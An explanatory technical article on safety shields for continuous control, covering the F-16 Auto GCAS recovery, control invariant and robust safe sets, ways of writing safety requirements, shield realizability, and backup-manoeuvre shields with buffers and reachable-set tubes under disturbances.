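# Safety shields for continuous control under disturbance

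## What a safety shield does and what can disturb it

A safety shield checks each command sent to a running machine and changes any command that would lead to a failure such as a crash or a fall. Engineers fit shields to aircraft, cars, drones and walking robots so that a pilot, a program or a learned policy can steer without anyone having to prove that every command is safe. Control engineers usually call a shield a "safety filter", and aerospace engineers call it "runtime assurance". A shield relies on a prediction of how the machine will move, and a gust, a shove, a worn motor or a faulty sensor can make that prediction wrong.

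One shield in regular service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. On 5 May 2016, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard pulled into a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity and passed out. The aircraft dived from 17,000 feet with its afterburner on, 55 degrees nose-down and at more than 600 knots (The Aviationist, *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot*, 2016). The instructor, flying a second F-16, radioed the student three times to recover. At about 8,700 feet, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up at about 5 g. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2022). The recovery had begun by the time the student woke to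 the instructor's voice and started to pull up.

The aircraft's predicted flight path triggered that recovery, regardless of the pilot's condition. Thuloweit, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a system that continuously compares this path with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. The autopilot acts when the two touch. The predicted path is the one the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery now, so the system can wait until a recovery would soon be too late. It then returns control to the pilot. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering.

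### The control loop

A machine under control goes round a loop. A computer reads the machine's state, meaning the list of numbers that suffices to predict what it will do next: for an aircraft, its position, speed, attitude and rates of rotation. A controller turns the state into a command and the actuators carry the command out. The laws of motion, or dynamics, then take the machine to a new state, which the computer reads at the next sampling step. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write one turn of the loop as

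x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

where x is the state, u the command and d the disturbance, which covers every influence on the motion that the controller does not choose. Commands come from a set U that reflects what the actuators can deliver. Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle, for example, so a recovery that needs less engine power lies outside its U. Disturbances come from a set D, the disturbance bound.

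The equation alone constrains very little. Hsu and colleagues point out that some choice of f and D will fit any recorded history; in the extreme case, the next state simply equals d. A guarantee is meaningful only if D is small, and it no longer holds when the real disturbance falls outside D. For this reason, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, treat the bound on the disturbance as part of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system has to work safely. The machine also keeps moving between samples, so checking safety at each sample does not automatically cover the time between them.

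The shield sits between the task controller (the pilot, program or learned policy) and the actuators. It receives the state and the proposed command, then sends the actuators either that command or a different one. The shield does not depend on how the task controller works. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a large practical advantage, since engineers can replace or retrain the task controller without verifying the shield again.

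### Why avoiding failure now is not enough

The designer first defines a failure set F, the states that the machine must never reach. F is usually specified by a margin function, which assigns each state a number that is negative exactly when the state is in F.

Being outside F now does not guarantee that the system can stay outside it. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 100 km/h has not crashed, so its state is outside F. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs v²/(2 × 8), or about 48 metres, to stop, where v is its speed in metres per second. It could stop within one metre only from 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h) or less. A shield that waited for the margin to run out would intervene too late for any command to help.

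What the shield has to protect is a set of states that the machine never needs to leave. A set is forward invariant under a particular controller if every path that starts inside it stays inside it. It is control invariant if some permitted controller can make it so. Allowing for disturbances, the condition on a set Ω becomes:

for every x in Ω there is a u in U such that f(x, u, d) is in Ω for every d in D.

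If Ω also avoids F, it is a safe set. Guaranteeing safety for all future time then only requires checking that the next step stays in Ω, because a machine in Ω always has a command that keeps it there.

Finding some safe set is easy. The set of parked cars is one, and Hsu and colleagues remark that a robot which stays safe by never moving may well go back to the shop. The useful object is the largest one, the maximal robust safe set. Oh and colleagues define it as

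Ω* = { x : some control policy keeps the state out of F for all t ≥ 0 under every disturbance policy with values in D }.

The order of the conditions matters because a single control policy has to cope with every disturbance, including those that respond to the state. Outside this set, no controller can rule out failure, though failure is not certain because the wind may happen to drop. Enlarging D can shrink this set but cannot expand it.

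Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect shield exists in principle. It changes a command only if that command could take the next state out of the maximal robust safe set, and it keeps the machine safe under any task controller. They add that such a shield is intractable to compute for most robots of practical interest. Working shields therefore use smaller sets, approximations or weaker guarantees.

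### Monitoring and intervening

A shield decides whether a proposed command is acceptable (monitoring) and, if it isn't, chooses what to send instead (intervening). Some monitors evaluate a precomputed function that scores states or commands for safety. Others, such as the one in Auto GCAS, simulate the motion ahead while the machine runs.

The simplest intervention replaces the command outright. If the monitor rejects what the task controller proposes, the shield sends the command of a backup controller, which for the car means full braking. The alternative is to correct the command as little as possible, by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

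choose the u in U closest to the proposed command, subject to f(x, u, d) being in Ω for every d in D.

A driver who asks for slightly too much speed then gets slightly less, where a switching shield would slam on the brakes.

Replacement is easier to build and verify, but if the task controller keeps pushing outwards at the edge of the safe set, control may flip back and forth between it and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues list the results as worn actuators, interrupted equipment and unhappy passengers. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until a release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Another is to blend the two commands gradually as the edge approaches. Least-change correction avoids most of the flipping, but it requires more computation at each step and a more demanding description of the safe set, commonly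 a control barrier function.

### What can go wrong

A shield that ignores disturbances can be close to useless. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports runs of a four-legged Unitree GO2 robot along a course three metres long and one metre wide, over a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates. With no shield, the slope consistently pushed the robot out of its permitted lane. With a shield that assumed zero disturbance, the robot still kept breaking the lane constraint. A shield built from 5,000 steps of disturbance data gathered on the same course succeeded in four runs out of five. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, and the data came from the test course itself, but the failure of the zero-disturbance shield is still clear.

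The slope is an outside force, as are wind, collisions and kicks. A disturbance can also be a changed parameter. If the machine is heavier than in the model, the floor has less grip, or a motor has worn, the same command produces a different motion. With actuator lag, the command takes effect late, and the machine continues as before until then.

The car example shows how large an effect each of these can have. The speeds below follow from the stopping-distance formula for a car that measures its distance to the wall as one metre.

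| Condition | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|
| Dry level road, instant brakes, exact measurement | 4.0 m/s |
| A slope adds 1 m/s² towards the wall | 3.7 m/s |
| A wet road halves the braking | 2.8 m/s |
| The brakes act 0.1 seconds late | 3.3 m/s |
| The true distance is 0.3 metres less than measured | 3.3 m/s |
| All four together | 1.7 m/s |

A shield designed for the top row allows speeds from which the car cannot stop under the conditions in any other row. One designed for the bottom row is safe in every row, but in good conditions it limits the car to less than half the speed it could safely use. Much of the difference between approaches to disturbance is in how they avoid being this restrictive all the time.

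Wrong measurements deserve separate attention, though Hsu and colleagues include them in the same symbol d for brevity. Sensor noise and hidden obstacles corrupt the state that the shield uses both to monitor and to intervene, so the shield itself can cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an Auto GCAS that misjudges which way is up because the inertial navigation system has failed. It could roll the aircraft inverted and pull it down into the ground. The Auto GCAS requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. Errors can also compound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, imagine a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, plans a path through it, and then has too little time to stop because its commands take effect late.

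The task controller can also be a source of danger. A learned policy may steer towards a wall at every step, and an unconscious pilot may leave the afterburner on. These commands do not formally count as a disturbance, because the shield receives each command before it takes effect and its guarantee covers every task controller. In practice, however, a task controller that keeps issuing such commands will hold the machine at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model is enough to take it outside.

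### Runtime assurance and shielding

Two engineering traditions arrived at this design. Engineers in aerospace and control software needed a way to use controllers too complex to verify. One influential answer was the Simplex architecture, which runs a high-performance controller and switches to a simpler, well-verified one when safety requires it. Crenshaw (2008) traces Simplex to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Lecture slides under that paper's title, *using simplicity to control complexity*, cite the Boeing 777, whose flight software pairs a sophisticated new controller with an older one based on the 747's. ASTM has since published a standard for Simplex-based runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft.

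Computer scientists first used the word "shield" for devices that correct the outputs of reactive systems, which are hardware or software that responds continually to inputs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to programs that learn by trial and error. They computed their shield from a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the computation, which starts with the failure states, adds every state from which the environment can force a failure whatever the program does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states are safe, and the shield is in effect a table of the actions allowed in each.

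This works for models with billions of states, but a continuous machine has infinitely many. One approach is to divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as one state, and *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that does so. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, six give a trillion, and the 36 state variables of the simulated four-legged robot that Oh and colleagues study would give 10⁷². Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of grid-based computation at about six continuous variables, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still describes the computation needed to find the maximal safe set as exponential in the number of variables. Larger cells help only up to a point, because a command is allowed in a cell only if it is safe from every state in that cell,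 and fewer commands meet this condition as cells grow.

Shields for aircraft and walking robots therefore need another way to allow for disturbances. Engineers have developed four, which they sometimes combine. They can fix a backup manoeuvre in advance and have the shield switch to it while it still works, as Auto GCAS does. They can assume a limit on the disturbance and keep the machine far enough inside the safe set that no disturbance within the limit can push it out. They can treat the disturbance as an opponent in a game and look for commands that keep the machine safe against its most damaging moves. Or they can describe the disturbance by a probability distribution and accept a stated chance of failure.

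## How the safety requirement is written down

A safety requirement starts as a sentence, such as "stay above the floor". The designer turns it into a margin function h(x), which must never drop below zero. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this for Guardrails, a shield that they flew on a modified F-16. They set a floor and a ceiling on altitude and limited the load factor, which is the force the pilot feels in multiples of gravity. With H for altitude in feet and N for load factor, four of their requirements look like this for an aircraft at 19,200 feet pulling 3 g:

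| Requirement | Margin function | Value | Value ÷ half the permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay above 18,700 ft | H − 18,700 | 500 ft | 0.25 |
| Stay below 22,700 ft | 22,700 − H | 3,500 ft | 1.75 |
| Pull at least 0.2 g | N − 0.2 | 2.8 g | 1.47 |
| Pull at most 4 g | 4 − N | 1.0 g | 0.53 |

A geofence is a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross. Its margin is the distance from the aircraft to the fence, h = n · (p − q), where p is the aircraft's horizontal position, q is a point on the fence and n is the unit vector perpendicular to the fence, pointing into the permitted side. Singletary and colleagues then converted this distance into a time to collision, because an aircraft one kilometre away reaches the fence in 20 seconds at 50 metres per second but in five at 200.

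The safety requirement for a walking robot is usually "don't fall", and the designer has to decide what counts as falling. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses three margins for a four-legged Unitree Go2: the trunk's clearance above the local terrain, its tilt, and the contact force on any part of the robot other than its feet. *Towards Terrain-Aware Safe Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots Using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2026) measures tilt from the slope of the ground and allows 10 degrees either way, so on a 15-degree slope the trunk may pitch between 5 and 25 degrees. Distance to obstacles is another margin, but its formula depends on surroundings the robot may not have seen yet. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) therefore makes the failure set a function of the environment, and the shield has to update that set as the robot moves.

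### Joining several requirements

A machine that must meet every requirement at once is safe exactly when the smallest margin is non-negative, so the designer can replace the list with h(x) = min(h₁(x), …, h_N(x)). Similarly, *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) uses the maximum for "or" and a change of sign for "not". For example, to avoid a rectangular obstacle, a robot must be to the left of it, to the right, above or below on the map, so the margin is the largest of the four distances.

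Scaling matters when the safety margins have different units. In the table, the load factor limit has the smallest raw margin, 1.0, but after scaling the smallest margin is that of the altitude floor, which is only 500 feet below the aircraft. Scaling never changes which states are safe, because it preserves the sign of every margin, but it does change the shield's measure of how close a state is to failure.

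The minimum also has kinks. At 20,700 feet, halfway between floor and ceiling, the two altitude margins are equal. Their minimum rises with altitude up to that height and falls above it, so it has no single slope there. Many shields built on control barrier functions need the slope to calculate how fast a command will use up the margin. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that using the minimum or maximum directly in the optimisation can make the commands jump.

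One remedy, which *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) develops, is a smooth function that never exceeds the minimum:

h_smooth(x) = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κh₁(x)) + … + e^(−κh_N(x)) )

The smooth minimum lies below the true minimum by at most (ln N)/κ for N margins, so any state that passes the smoothed test is safe. With the four scaled margins above and κ = 10, the gap is at most 0.14, or about 280 feet of altitude. The gap is largest where all the margins are equal and almost zero where only one is small. A larger κ shrinks the gap but makes the smooth minimum bend more sharply.

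Other designs avoid the problem. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) points out that a shield needs no slope if it compares the margin at one time step with the margin at the next. Guardrails needs only Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the margin changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state, and taking the minimum preserves this property.

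### Why the shield defends a smaller set

Meeting the requirement now is rarely enough, as the car approaching the wall showed. For an aircraft the shortfall follows from the simplified flight model that Singletary and colleagues use. Suppose the wings are level, the speed V is constant and the full load factor N arrives at once. An aircraft diving at an angle γ then loses this much height before it is level:

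height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(N − cos γ)/(N − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and 4 g, recovering from a 30-degree dive takes about 580 feet, and from a 60-degree dive about 2,060 feet. An aircraft 300 feet above the floor in a 30-degree dive has a positive margin and will still break the floor.

The requirements also interact. The 30-degree recovery would take only about 250 feet with a limit of 8 g, so a lower limit set to protect the pilot makes some states near the floor unsafe. The set of states that satisfy all the requirements is therefore usually not control invariant, and the shield has to keep the system within a smaller set inside it.

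Some designers choose the smaller set by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) defines failure as the trunk dropping below 0.1 metres, but on the small A1 robot the shield takes over as soon as the trunk's height leaves the range of 0.2 to 0.3 metres, or when the robot tips or moves sideways too much. The researchers tuned these triggers on the real robot while it followed random commands. More systematic methods compute the set by simulating a backup manoeuvre or by solving a game against the disturbance.

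### Requirements with memory

Requirements such as "do not loop" or "return within ten seconds" depend on what the machine did earlier, so no function of position and speed alone can express them. The usual solution is to add the relevant history to the state. For "return within ten seconds", a timer τ that starts when the machine leaves its permitted region gives an ordinary margin, h = 10 − τ. For more complicated rules, designers use an automaton, a diagram of modes and the conditions for moving between them, with some modes marked as failures.

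Temporal logic is a compact notation for such rules. It adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic, and software can translate its formulas into automata. The classical version handles only true-or-false statements. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields from a version that also admits statements about numbers. Their running example has an input x, which the environment chooses, an output y, which the system chooses, and two rules:

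- whenever x is below 10, the next y must be above 9;
- whenever x is 10 or more, y must be no greater than x.

Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the controller proposes y = 11 at the second step. The first rule requires y to be more than 9, and the second allows at most 10. The only whole number that satisfies both is 10, so the shield sends 10 instead of 11. The shield only has to store whether the last x was below 10.

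In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues consider a timed requirement for a car engine. When the engine leaves its high-power mode, the error in its air-fuel ratio has to settle below 2% within a stated window. They add time as a variable and turn the limits of the window into further true-or-false statements for the automaton to track. They also show that a shield built without regard to the numbers behind such statements may require "x + y ≤ 1.53", "x ≥ 1" and "y ≥ 1" all to be true, which is impossible. Their method finds these impossible combinations at design time and removes them from the shield's options.

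### Realizability

Rules that look harmless can still leave a shield with nothing safe to send. If the first rule in the example above required the next y to exceed 10, the inputs 5 and 10 would leave no permitted output, although each rule is easy to obey by itself. A specification is realizable if this can never happen. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition as follows, with φ for the rules:

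for every observation o and every shield memory m, there is a command u such that φ(u, o, m) holds.

Realizability is close to control invariance. Alshiekh and colleagues had already ensured realizability for finite models. Kim and colleagues extended the check to continuous states and commands, where it may never finish if rules can refer back to earlier values without limit. They prove that it always finishes for a restricted class of rules, in which the current values and the command fully determine the next value of everything the rule mentions. A rule against re-entering a region can then refer to the position the command will produce, rather than to earlier positions.

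The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without a map, using 23 laser distance readings. Each command turns the robot and then moves it a short way. One set of rules forbids turns and moves that would hit something at the next step. The robot has no momentum in this model, so standing still normally satisfies these rules. A second set, meant to stop the robot from dithering, forbids repeating an action in the same place within a time window. This prevents the robot from standing still for long, so the two sets together may not be realizable.

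The risk was real. With a memory of 100 steps and actions sorted into a coarse grid of 3, the shield ran out of permitted commands in 336 of 500 episodes. With a grid of 30 it never did, yet the check proved that this version too could run out. Kim and colleagues used a version that passed the check for the remaining tests. These are the results for their best-trained agent and for the same agent deprived of its laser readings, over 500 runs each:

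| Shield | Trained agent: success / collision | Agent without readings: success / collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 3% | 22% / 78% |
| Collision rules | 87% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90% / 0% | 47% / 1% |
| The same, choosing the permitted turn closest to the agent's | 92% / 0% | 69% / 1% |

With the collision rules alone, in many runs where the blind agent would have crashed, it instead swung back and forth until time ran out. Adding the loop rule recovered some of these runs. In a second test, with four agents crossing one another's paths, the shield cut the collision rate from 35–49% to zero.

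The method checks every conceivable state, so it can reject a specification because of states that the shielded robot would never reach. Kim and colleagues also do not guarantee that the shield finds its command in real time. They attribute the 1% of collisions to obstacles that the robot could not fully observe, and suggest fitting more sensors. The proof guarantees a command that obeys the rules, but the rules cover only what the sensors detect.

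### Disturbances and starting states

"The aircraft stays above 18,700 feet" is not yet a guarantee, since the aircraft might start below the floor. Besides the disturbance bound D, the full statement has to name X₀, the set of permitted starting states:

for every starting state in X₀ and every disturbance in D, h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0

The choice of D affects X₀. The 30-degree recovery described above lasts about 3.5 seconds, so a steady downdraught of 10 metres per second adds roughly 115 feet to the altitude lost. A state 600 feet above the floor is inside X₀ if D contains only still air and outside it if D includes that downdraught.

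Published guarantees differ widely in these parts, and comparing their margin functions alone would not reveal the differences. The flight model behind Guardrails leaves out wind. Kim and colleagues assume that the next state is fully predictable. Oh and colleagues allow for pushes of up to 30 newtons on the robot's torso, in any direction and at any point. Their theorem covers only starting states from which the task is still achievable.

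Even with the right margin function, a shield can fail if it does not account for a disturbance. In *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025), a constant 6-volt disturbance on a robot arm's waist motor pushed the arm's tip across a virtual wall when the shield ignored the disturbance. A shield that compensated for it kept the tip on the permitted side.

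*Safety with Agency* (2025) treats the failure set and the permitted commands as core parts of the operational design domain, which it likens to a social contract between the robot's operator, the public and policymakers. On that view, choosing the disturbance set D is partly a public decision about which winds and shoves the robot must withstand.

### Failures that resist a formula

Some failures are easy to see but hard to write as a formula. For example, a household robot should not spill a bag of sweets, but a formula for spilling would need the position of every sweet and a model of how the bag folds. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead learned the margin function from labelled camera images.

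Their design has three parts. A world model, which is a neural network trained on recordings of the robot, compresses each camera view into a list of numbers z and predicts how a command will change z. A classifier trained on images that people have labelled safe or failed then supplies the margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. Finally, a learning algorithm approximates a value V(z), the worst margin ahead if the robot does its best from now on:

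V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over commands u of V(next z) }

V is negative in states where failure is unavoidable, even if it has not happened yet. The shield predicts the result of each proposed command and switches to a learned safety policy when V would fall below a small threshold.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others. It was allowed to touch and tilt the neighbouring blocks but not topple them, so a ban on contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure of 28 steps, the classifier labelled only the last image as a failure, but V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 runs, the shield reduced topplings from 36% to 20%.

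For the test with real sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories, 150 of which ended in a spill. They then applied the shield to a policy that had learned a bad grip from demonstrations in which the bag was sealed. The shield reduced spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15, and three of those four lost a single Skittle. It also worked on Skittles bags in new colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong, and that it needs training examples of failure.

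### The objection that a shield enforces only what was written

A shield protects only against failures that someone has specified or labelled. It can also satisfy its specification without the robot completing its task. Oh and colleagues set their simulated robot to jump a 25-centimetre gap under a shield required only to avoid failure. The robot stayed safe in 86% of 1,000 episodes but crossed the gap in fewer than 1%. When they rewrote the requirement as "reach the far side safely and stay safe there", the robot succeeded in 87% with the same underlying walking policy.

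Wu and colleagues argue that usually only a small part of what a system should do is critical to safety, so the specification can be short. People can inspect a short specification more easily than a learned controller, but inspecting it will not reveal hazards that nobody has thought of.

The best approach so far is to include unfamiliarity in the safety requirement. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train several networks to predict the same next state and measure their disagreement, w, which is high where the training data were thin. The margin ℓ(z) then becomes min{ℓ(z), k(ε − w)}, where k is a positive scaling factor and ε is a threshold, set using held-out recordings so that w rarely exceeds it in familiar situations. With this margin, the shield steers away from both known failures and situations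 that its model cannot predict.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% with no shield, 30% with a shield that covered only known failures, and 20% with one that also covered unfamiliar situations. The extra caution raised the share of commands that the shield replaced from 7% to 38%, and the share of unfinished runs from 1% to 8%. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbance. The model can also be wrong about situations that resemble its training data. The networks may then make the same false prediction, and the margin stays positive.

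## Switching to a backup manoeuvre that has been checked in advance

The simplest of the four approaches keeps a trusted manoeuvre, such as braking or a pull-up, available at all times. The shield lets the task controller do anything that leaves the manoeuvre usable, and starts the manoeuvre just before it would no longer work.

This design is appealing because it leaves engineers little to verify. Hobbs and colleagues note that makers of commercial aircraft must show safety against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing cannot establish a rate that low for a neural network, and large networks are often too complex to prove safe. A pull-up, by contrast, has one purpose and a short program. Engineers can analyse it once and then pair it with any task controller.

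The design also avoids the exponential amount of computation needed to work through every state in advance. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, points out that checking only the current state while the machine runs takes far less computation. The check can also include obstacles that nobody knew about at design time, provided the sensors locate them accurately.

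### The switching rule and its proof

Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, needs three things: a model f of the motion, a backup controller b, and a backup set B of states in which b keeps the machine safe for ever. For the car, B is the set of parked states. A state is recoverable if b would take the machine from there into B within N steps without entering the failure set F on the way. At every time step the shield does the following:

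1. It predicts the state x′ = f(x, u) that the proposed command u would produce.
2. It simulates the backup controller from x′ for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated path reaches B without touching F, it sends u.
4. Otherwise it sends the backup command b(x).

If the computer runs out of time during step 2, the shield can simply treat x′ as unrecoverable and send b(x).

We prove by induction that this rule keeps the machine safe. If the machine starts in B, its first state is recoverable. For the inductive step, we consider the two commands the shield might send in any recoverable state x.

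- If it sends u, it has just found x′ to be recoverable. The model is exact, so x′ is where the machine goes.
- If it sends b(x), the machine moves one step along the backup path from x. That path was already known to reach B safely, and what remains of it is one step shorter. If x was in B already, b keeps it there.

Either way, the next state is recoverable, and so is every state after it. No recoverable state lies in F, so the machine never fails. This holds for any task controller, including a neural network or one that picks actions at random.

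Bastani tested the rule in simulation on a cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole. A neural network trained on runs of 200 steps kept the pole within its limit of 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) in runs of that length. In runs of 1,000 steps it almost always broke the limit, while the shielded network stayed safe throughout. The longer runs put the network in conditions it hadn't been trained for but didn't change the physics, so the shield's model remained exact. The experiment therefore confirms that the shield can keep the system safe when the task controller is bad, but it doesn't test the shield under a disturbance.

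A poor backup makes the shield restrictive. When Bastani removed the part of the backup that stops a moving cart, the cart stayed safe but hardly travelled, because almost no moving state was recoverable. Choosing the manoeuvre also takes judgement, because stopping can be dangerous. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* that a car on a motorway should pull onto the hard shoulder before stopping. Some machines also need active control to stay at rest. A balanced pole falls when disturbed unless a feedback controller corrects it, so Bastani computes a region around the upright position from which the controller provably keeps the pole up. Humanoid robots are harder still, because many cannot stop safely in mid-stride.

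### Measuring the room that is left

The switching rule gives a yes or a no. Guardrails, the shield that Singletary and colleagues built for aircraft, instead computes how close the backup would come to failing:

h_I(x) = min{ smallest h(φ(θ, x)) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T,  h_B(φ(T, x)) }

Here φ(θ, x) is the state the machine would reach after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from x. The first term is the worst safety margin along that path. The second term tests whether the path ends in the backup set B, since h_B is zero or more exactly when a state is in B. The states with h_I ≥ 0 form a control invariant set because, as before, following the backup from any of them keeps the machine on a path that has already passed the test.

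The backup manoeuvre in Guardrails is a level turn through 180 degrees. Its radius at a bank angle φ* is V²/(g tan φ*), or about 2,350 metres at 200 metres per second and 60 degrees. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence 2,000 metres away therefore has a present margin of 2,000 metres but an h_I of about −350 metres, even before allowing for the time to roll into the turn. The simulation has to run for at least 37 seconds to cover the whole turn.

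The 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, already used above, is a simpler example. Treated as a circular arc, the 4 g pull-up has a radius of 200²/(3 × 9.81), or about 1,359 metres, because gravity cancels roughly one of the four g. The height lost comes out close to the earlier 580 feet:

1,359 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 182 metres.

From 200 metres above the floor, the worst margin along the backup path is thus 18 metres.

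Singletary and colleagues use h_I to mix the two commands instead of switching between them:

u = (1 − λ) · u_task + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I))

The weight λ is 1 at the boundary of the safe set, where the backup has full control, and falls towards zero inside it at a rate set by the constant β. With β = 0.02 per metre, λ is 0.02 when the backup path would clear the floor by 200 metres, 0.14 at 100 metres and 0.70 at 18 metres. A pilot asking for 1 g at 18 metres would get about 3.1 g.

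Blending takes little computation because it needs the value of h_I but not its slope, which would require working out how the whole simulated path shifts with each state variable. This helped make the method practical for the F-16 flights. Singletary and colleagues prove that the blended command keeps the machine in the safe set, but their theorem treats time as continuous, so a computer that holds each command for a tenth of a second needs a small extra safety margin.

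### How a disturbance breaks the proof

Suppose the shield in the dive example uses the switching rule and checks ten times a second. The aircraft is 190 metres above the floor and the pilot wants to continue the dive. One more step would bring it to 180 metres, but recovery takes 182 metres, so the shield starts the pull-up. In still air the aircraft levels out 8 metres above the floor.

If the earlier downdraught of 10 metres per second begins at the same moment, it carries the aircraft down an extra 36 metres during the pull-up, to 28 metres below the floor. The proof fails in its second case, which assumes that sending b(x) moves the machine to the next point on the simulated path. In the downdraught, the aircraft arrives a metre lower at each step. After eight steps the 8-metre margin is gone and the state is no longer recoverable, even though the shield is working as designed.

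Other errors have effects of a similar size or larger:

| Condition | Height needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Still air, 4 g at once | 182 m |
| Downdraught of 10 m/s | 218 m |
| Aircraft reaches only 3.5 g | 219 m |
| Pull-up begins one second late | 282 m |
| One second late, in the downdraught | 328 m |

The one-second delay adds 100 metres because the aircraft keeps descending at 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres per second. In the last row, the downdraught also acts during that second.

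This fragility comes from the design's main attraction, which is that the shield interferes as little as possible. By waiting until the last moment to switch, it uses up the margin that could have absorbed an error. Hobbs and colleagues therefore regard runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the task controller. A competent controller seldom brings the machine to the point where the shield must switch.

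### Buffers, tubes and sampled paths

The quickest fix is to add a buffer. If the shield treats the floor as 146 metres higher than it is, the aircraft survives both the delay and the downdraught, but every recovery from this dive begins at 328 metres, even on a calm day. A fixed buffer is also hard to size, because errors build up over time. Recovery from a 60-degree dive takes about 7.1 seconds, so the same downdraught pushes the aircraft down 71 metres instead of 36. A buffer large enough for the steeper dive is needlessly large for the shallower dive.

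The shield can deal with this by checking a tube of possible paths. For each time step, it computes the set of all states the machine could reach under any disturbance within the bound, instead of simulating a single state. For vertical winds of up to 10 metres per second, the set extends 10 metres further up and down for every second of the manoeuvre. The shield accepts a command only if the whole tube avoids F and ends inside B, and B must also remain safe under the disturbance. The induction then holds again, because wherever the wind pushes the machine next, its new state lies on a path the shield has already checked.

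Inala and colleagues use such sets to deal with another driver. They assume that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure of avoiding a crash will brake at some minimum rate, but may steer in any direction. Without this assumption, the robot car would have to keep an enormous distance. The shield computes every position the other car could reach if the assumption holds, and checks whether the robot car can brake to a halt without entering any of them. The computed set is deliberately too large, so the shield sometimes brakes unnecessarily. In simulations, including some in which people drove the other car from a keyboard, the shield prevented accidents even when the task controller ignored other drivers. The guarantee depends on the other driver braking as assumed, which a distracted driver may not do.

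For complicated dynamics an exact tube may be out of reach, but a computer can simulate the backup many times with random disturbances and draw a box around the results at each time step. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, worked out how many simulations this takes. For a state with n variables, the number of paths M has to satisfy

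M ≥ [ n ln(2eM/n) + ln(4/δ) ] / ε²

where e is the base of natural logarithms, ε is the share of outcomes that may fall outside the box, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a box that misses more than this. With four variables, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula requires about 19,000 paths for each check. The allowances for the separate time steps then add up over the length of the manoeuvre.

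Li and Bastani's backup controller plans a path to a resting state and corrects its course along the way. To leave room for these corrections, it plans within a safe region shrunk by the size of the boxes, so the buffer varies along the path. They compared this robust shield with Bastani's original one on the cart and pole and on two simulated vehicles, adding small random changes to the velocities. The original shield was only slightly safer than no shield, while the robust one had no failures in 50 scenarios with three random seeds. On the hardest task, steering a car-like vehicle between obstacles, the robust shield lowered the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%.

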